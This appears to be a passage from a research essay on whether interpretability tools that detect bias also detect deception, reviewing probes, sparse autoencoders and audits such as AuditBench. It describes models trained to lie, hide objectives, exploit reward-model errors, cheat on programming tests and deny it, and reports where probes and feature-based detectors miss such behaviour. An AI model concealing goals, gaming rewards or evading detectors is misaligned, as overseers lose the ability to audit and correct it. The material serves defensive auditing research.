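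### What detectors have found in lying models

FAR.AI's essay argues that overseers need access to a model's internals because a model that holds a secret goal and always denies it may leave no evidence in its outputs. The essay demonstrates this with a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having any hidden goal. Questioning the model did not reveal the goal. The demonstration is weaker than the argument because the word appears in the model's answers, and an auditor who compared physics answers with others might notice it.

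Probes have done well on some tests of lying, although the *AgentDecept* probe missed most falsified runs once researchers held false alarms to 1%.

SAE features have done worse. *The Secret Agenda* tested 38 models with an invented transcript of a party game modelled on Secret Hitler. In the transcript, the game is in round six and the model is the secret Fascist leader. The other players demand to know its allegiance, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. The game has a law against lying, but the next president can pardon offenders. All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the study shows that lying was common in this set-up but can't rank the models.

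The researchers then checked SAE features on Gemma, Google's open model. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy, was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 such features didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. The steering tool could control at least some topics, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

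A feature for bananas concerns what a text is about, and so does a feature for betrayal if its label comes from stories about traitors. But lying about one's team in a game involves no talk of betrayal. SAEs may therefore contain good features for text about deception but poor ones, or none, for the act of deceiving. This problem did not arise for the gender features in SHIFT, because the classifier was responding to words about women.

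The same study had better results with features that had no labels. A Llama model answered 149 prompts about insider trading, and the responses were sorted by whether the model made the illegal trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. The features' overall pattern of activity differed visibly between trades and refusals. However, the features that differed most were for subjects such as quantities in structured data, securities regulation and trade-execution code. A model writes about quantities and orders when it makes a trade but not when it refuses, so the pattern may reflect what the responses contained and have little to do with dishonesty.

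The game is also role-play, so a deception feature that stays inactive during it could be working correctly.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about a model's intent by training it to hide an objective they chose. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52, trained it to exploit 47, and trained it never to reveal this objective.

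The model also exploited the other five errors. The 52 behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly rate them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. That evidence is the closest thing in this research to ground truth about a model's objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three found the answer, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the training data. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searching the SAE features that became active until one led to training documents about reward-model errors.

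Anthropic found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, turned up the same documents equally well, although the SAE method had at first looked like a way to read a model's hidden knowledge. The SAE did better when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. Searching for the chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off changed whether chocolate appeared in the recipe.

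The same combination of reading and editing identified race in the hiring study, and here it worked on a model with a concealed aim. This is some of the better evidence that methods for finding bias also work on deception. But the researchers warned that real models may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them, and said their work doesn't yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

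A much larger test had less favourable results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks (2026), trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it tended not to admit. Several of these behaviours are themselves social constructs. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

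An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
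| Plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work through prompts, not activations. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Activation oracles beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which fits the report by Barez and colleagues that such tools gave auditing agents no clear gain.

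The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. Tools that read or edit activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder form of training against confession. With the stronger form, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. The Claude model in Anthropic's audit had also learned about reward-model errors from documents, which may be part of why SAEs looked promising there.

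One model in the collection gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Of the 14 behaviours, this is the most like discrimination, because the treatment depends on who the person is. None of the activation tools helped to find it, but one prompting tool found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The SAEs and oracles probably did poorly because they were applied to activations from 50 general questions about the model, which didn't lead it to represent where a user worked. Karvonen and Marks already suspected racial bias and read activations while their models were judging candidates. Hidden biases and hidden plans are both harder to find when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

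The agent may also be part of the problem. In one case, it was investigating a model that cheats on programming tests. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding without working out what the features meant. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, a small model by current standards, and a more capable one might have got more from the same tool.

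In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to conceal a user's gender, then compared tools that read activations with tools that only use prompts. This case combines the two problems more neatly, because the model hides the user's gender but researchers know it and can check whether a tool has recovered it. If a method recovers gender when a model doesn't conceal it but fails here, that would show that concealment is the obstacle. A method that works in both cases would still have found only a fact about the user, not the model's goals.

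### Bias edits and other safety behaviour

If bias and dishonesty shared some internal mechanisms, an edit aimed at one might change the other. *SteeringSafety* applied five editing methods to three small open models and measured the effects on 17 sets of questions. Two sets tested bias. One used multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes, and the other asked whether the model agreed with toxic statements about particular groups.

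The study measures side effects by how much the scores on all the other tests change:

side effect = √(average of (score after − score before)²).

If four other tests change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the side effect is √(25/4), or 2.5 points. Improvements count as side effects too, because the edit wasn't meant to cause them.

Bias edits had modest benefits, always below 20% on the study's measure, perhaps because the models already did well. The edits also changed how often Gemma and Qwen models made things up, in directions the researchers couldn't predict. In one Qwen experiment, reducing stereotyped answers made the model more willing to agree with toxic statements.

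Making things up isn't the same as deceiving, so this is only weak evidence that bias and deception share mechanisms. The edit might have disturbed the model in general. Still, a developer who removes a race direction from a deployed model should retest any lie detector trained on the model's activations, because the edit changes them.

The effects of edits aimed at other targets were just as hard to predict. When researchers removed the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests, two of the models became less likely to slip a changed opinion into a text they had been asked to rephrase. An overseer might have expected weaker safeguards to make a model less honest in general.

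### Comparing rankings of methods

A direct test of transfer would rank several methods on bias tasks and again on tasks with concealed objectives, then compare the rankings. If the rankings largely agreed, researchers could use quick bias studies to choose which tools to develop, even if every method did worse on deception. Low agreement would mean that only a small share of lessons transfers, at least for choosing tools, and that share decided the earlier calculation about how to spend research time.

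The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

*SteeringSafety* contains the data for a partial version. It gives each method a ratio of benefit to side effects when steering for less bias, for answering harmful requests, and for making fewer things up. These are its ratios for Qwen-2.5-7B:

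| Method | Bias | Harmful requests | Making things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method from *Representation Engineering* | 8.70 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Ablation | 6.76 | 4.48 | 0.49 |
| Adding the main axis of variation | 5.18 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Affine edit | 2.09 | 9.40 | 1.16 |
| Adding a difference of averages | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Between bias and making things up, the five methods' ranks change by 1, 2, 0, 3 and 0 places. The squares of these changes add up to 14, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The correlation between bias and harmful requests is also 0.3. For Llama, bias has a correlation of 0.1 with making things up and 0.7 with harmful requests. For Gemma, the correlations are −0.1 and −0.4, but the second leaves out ablation, which has no ratio for harmful requests.

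These correlations are low on average, but five methods are too few to show much. Two random rankings of five items correlate at 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries. The result also depends on whether side effects count. When they don't, ablation and the affine edit were generally the strongest methods for both bias and harmful requests. Neither of the other targets is deception, either. Still, the rankings changed less when the researchers varied the size of the Qwen model than when they varied the target behaviour, as one would expect if the best method depends on the concept.

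Researchers need to know that a bias ranking is stable before they compare it with anything else. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs by having a language model judge the features in place of a person. A later version in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, trains a biased classifier, switches off the features most associated with the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

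Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this score shouldn't be used to rank SAEs. When the test switched off 500 features, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. Scores for the same SAE also varied so much between runs that only differences of about 0.09 between SAEs were meaningful, on a score of 0.35. Chanin then built artificial data with 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's quality was known, and found that better SAEs tended to score lower when many features were switched off. A test of how well an SAE isolates gender can therefore apparently be unreliable even when each person's gender is known.

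Across all the informative measures Chanin examined, rankings agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (0.44) and hardly at all when they were similar (0.08). Unstable rankings put a ceiling on any comparison. As a rough rule,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations each ranking has with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, even perfect transfer would show up as a correlation of only 0.5, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that bias is a poor guide to deception.

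A good version of the test would therefore use many tasks on each side. The most reliable SAE measure in Chanin's audit used 113 data sets, while the bias score used two. The bias side could include the résumé swaps, the biographies of nurses and professors, and political leaning. The deception side could include the AuditBench models, Anthropic's model with the hidden objective, and measurement tampering. Each method should get the same models, computing budget and limit on false alarms. Testing ten or more methods would make chance agreement much less likely.

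The researchers should also split the bias tasks in half and compare how the methods rank on each half. If the methods rank differently on race and on politics, we shouldn't expect them to rank the same on deception. If the rank correlation fell from 0.8 between bias tasks to 0.2 between bias and concealed objectives, that would be evidence against transfer, but a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would mean little.

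AuditBench could be an easy starting point, since it reports how every tool did on every model. None of its 14 behaviours is prejudice by race or gender, but someone could add a model that favours one race in hiring and denies it, train it in the same ways, and run the same agent on it. Only what the model conceals would change. Repeating the test without the training against confession would show how much concealment matters.

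Researchers would plant all of these objectives, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model. The ranking of their tools also depended on how they had trained the target, so researchers should report the test's correlation separately for each kind of training. If the bias ranking predicted success only on the models easiest to audit, it would be a poor guide to the models overseers worry about most.
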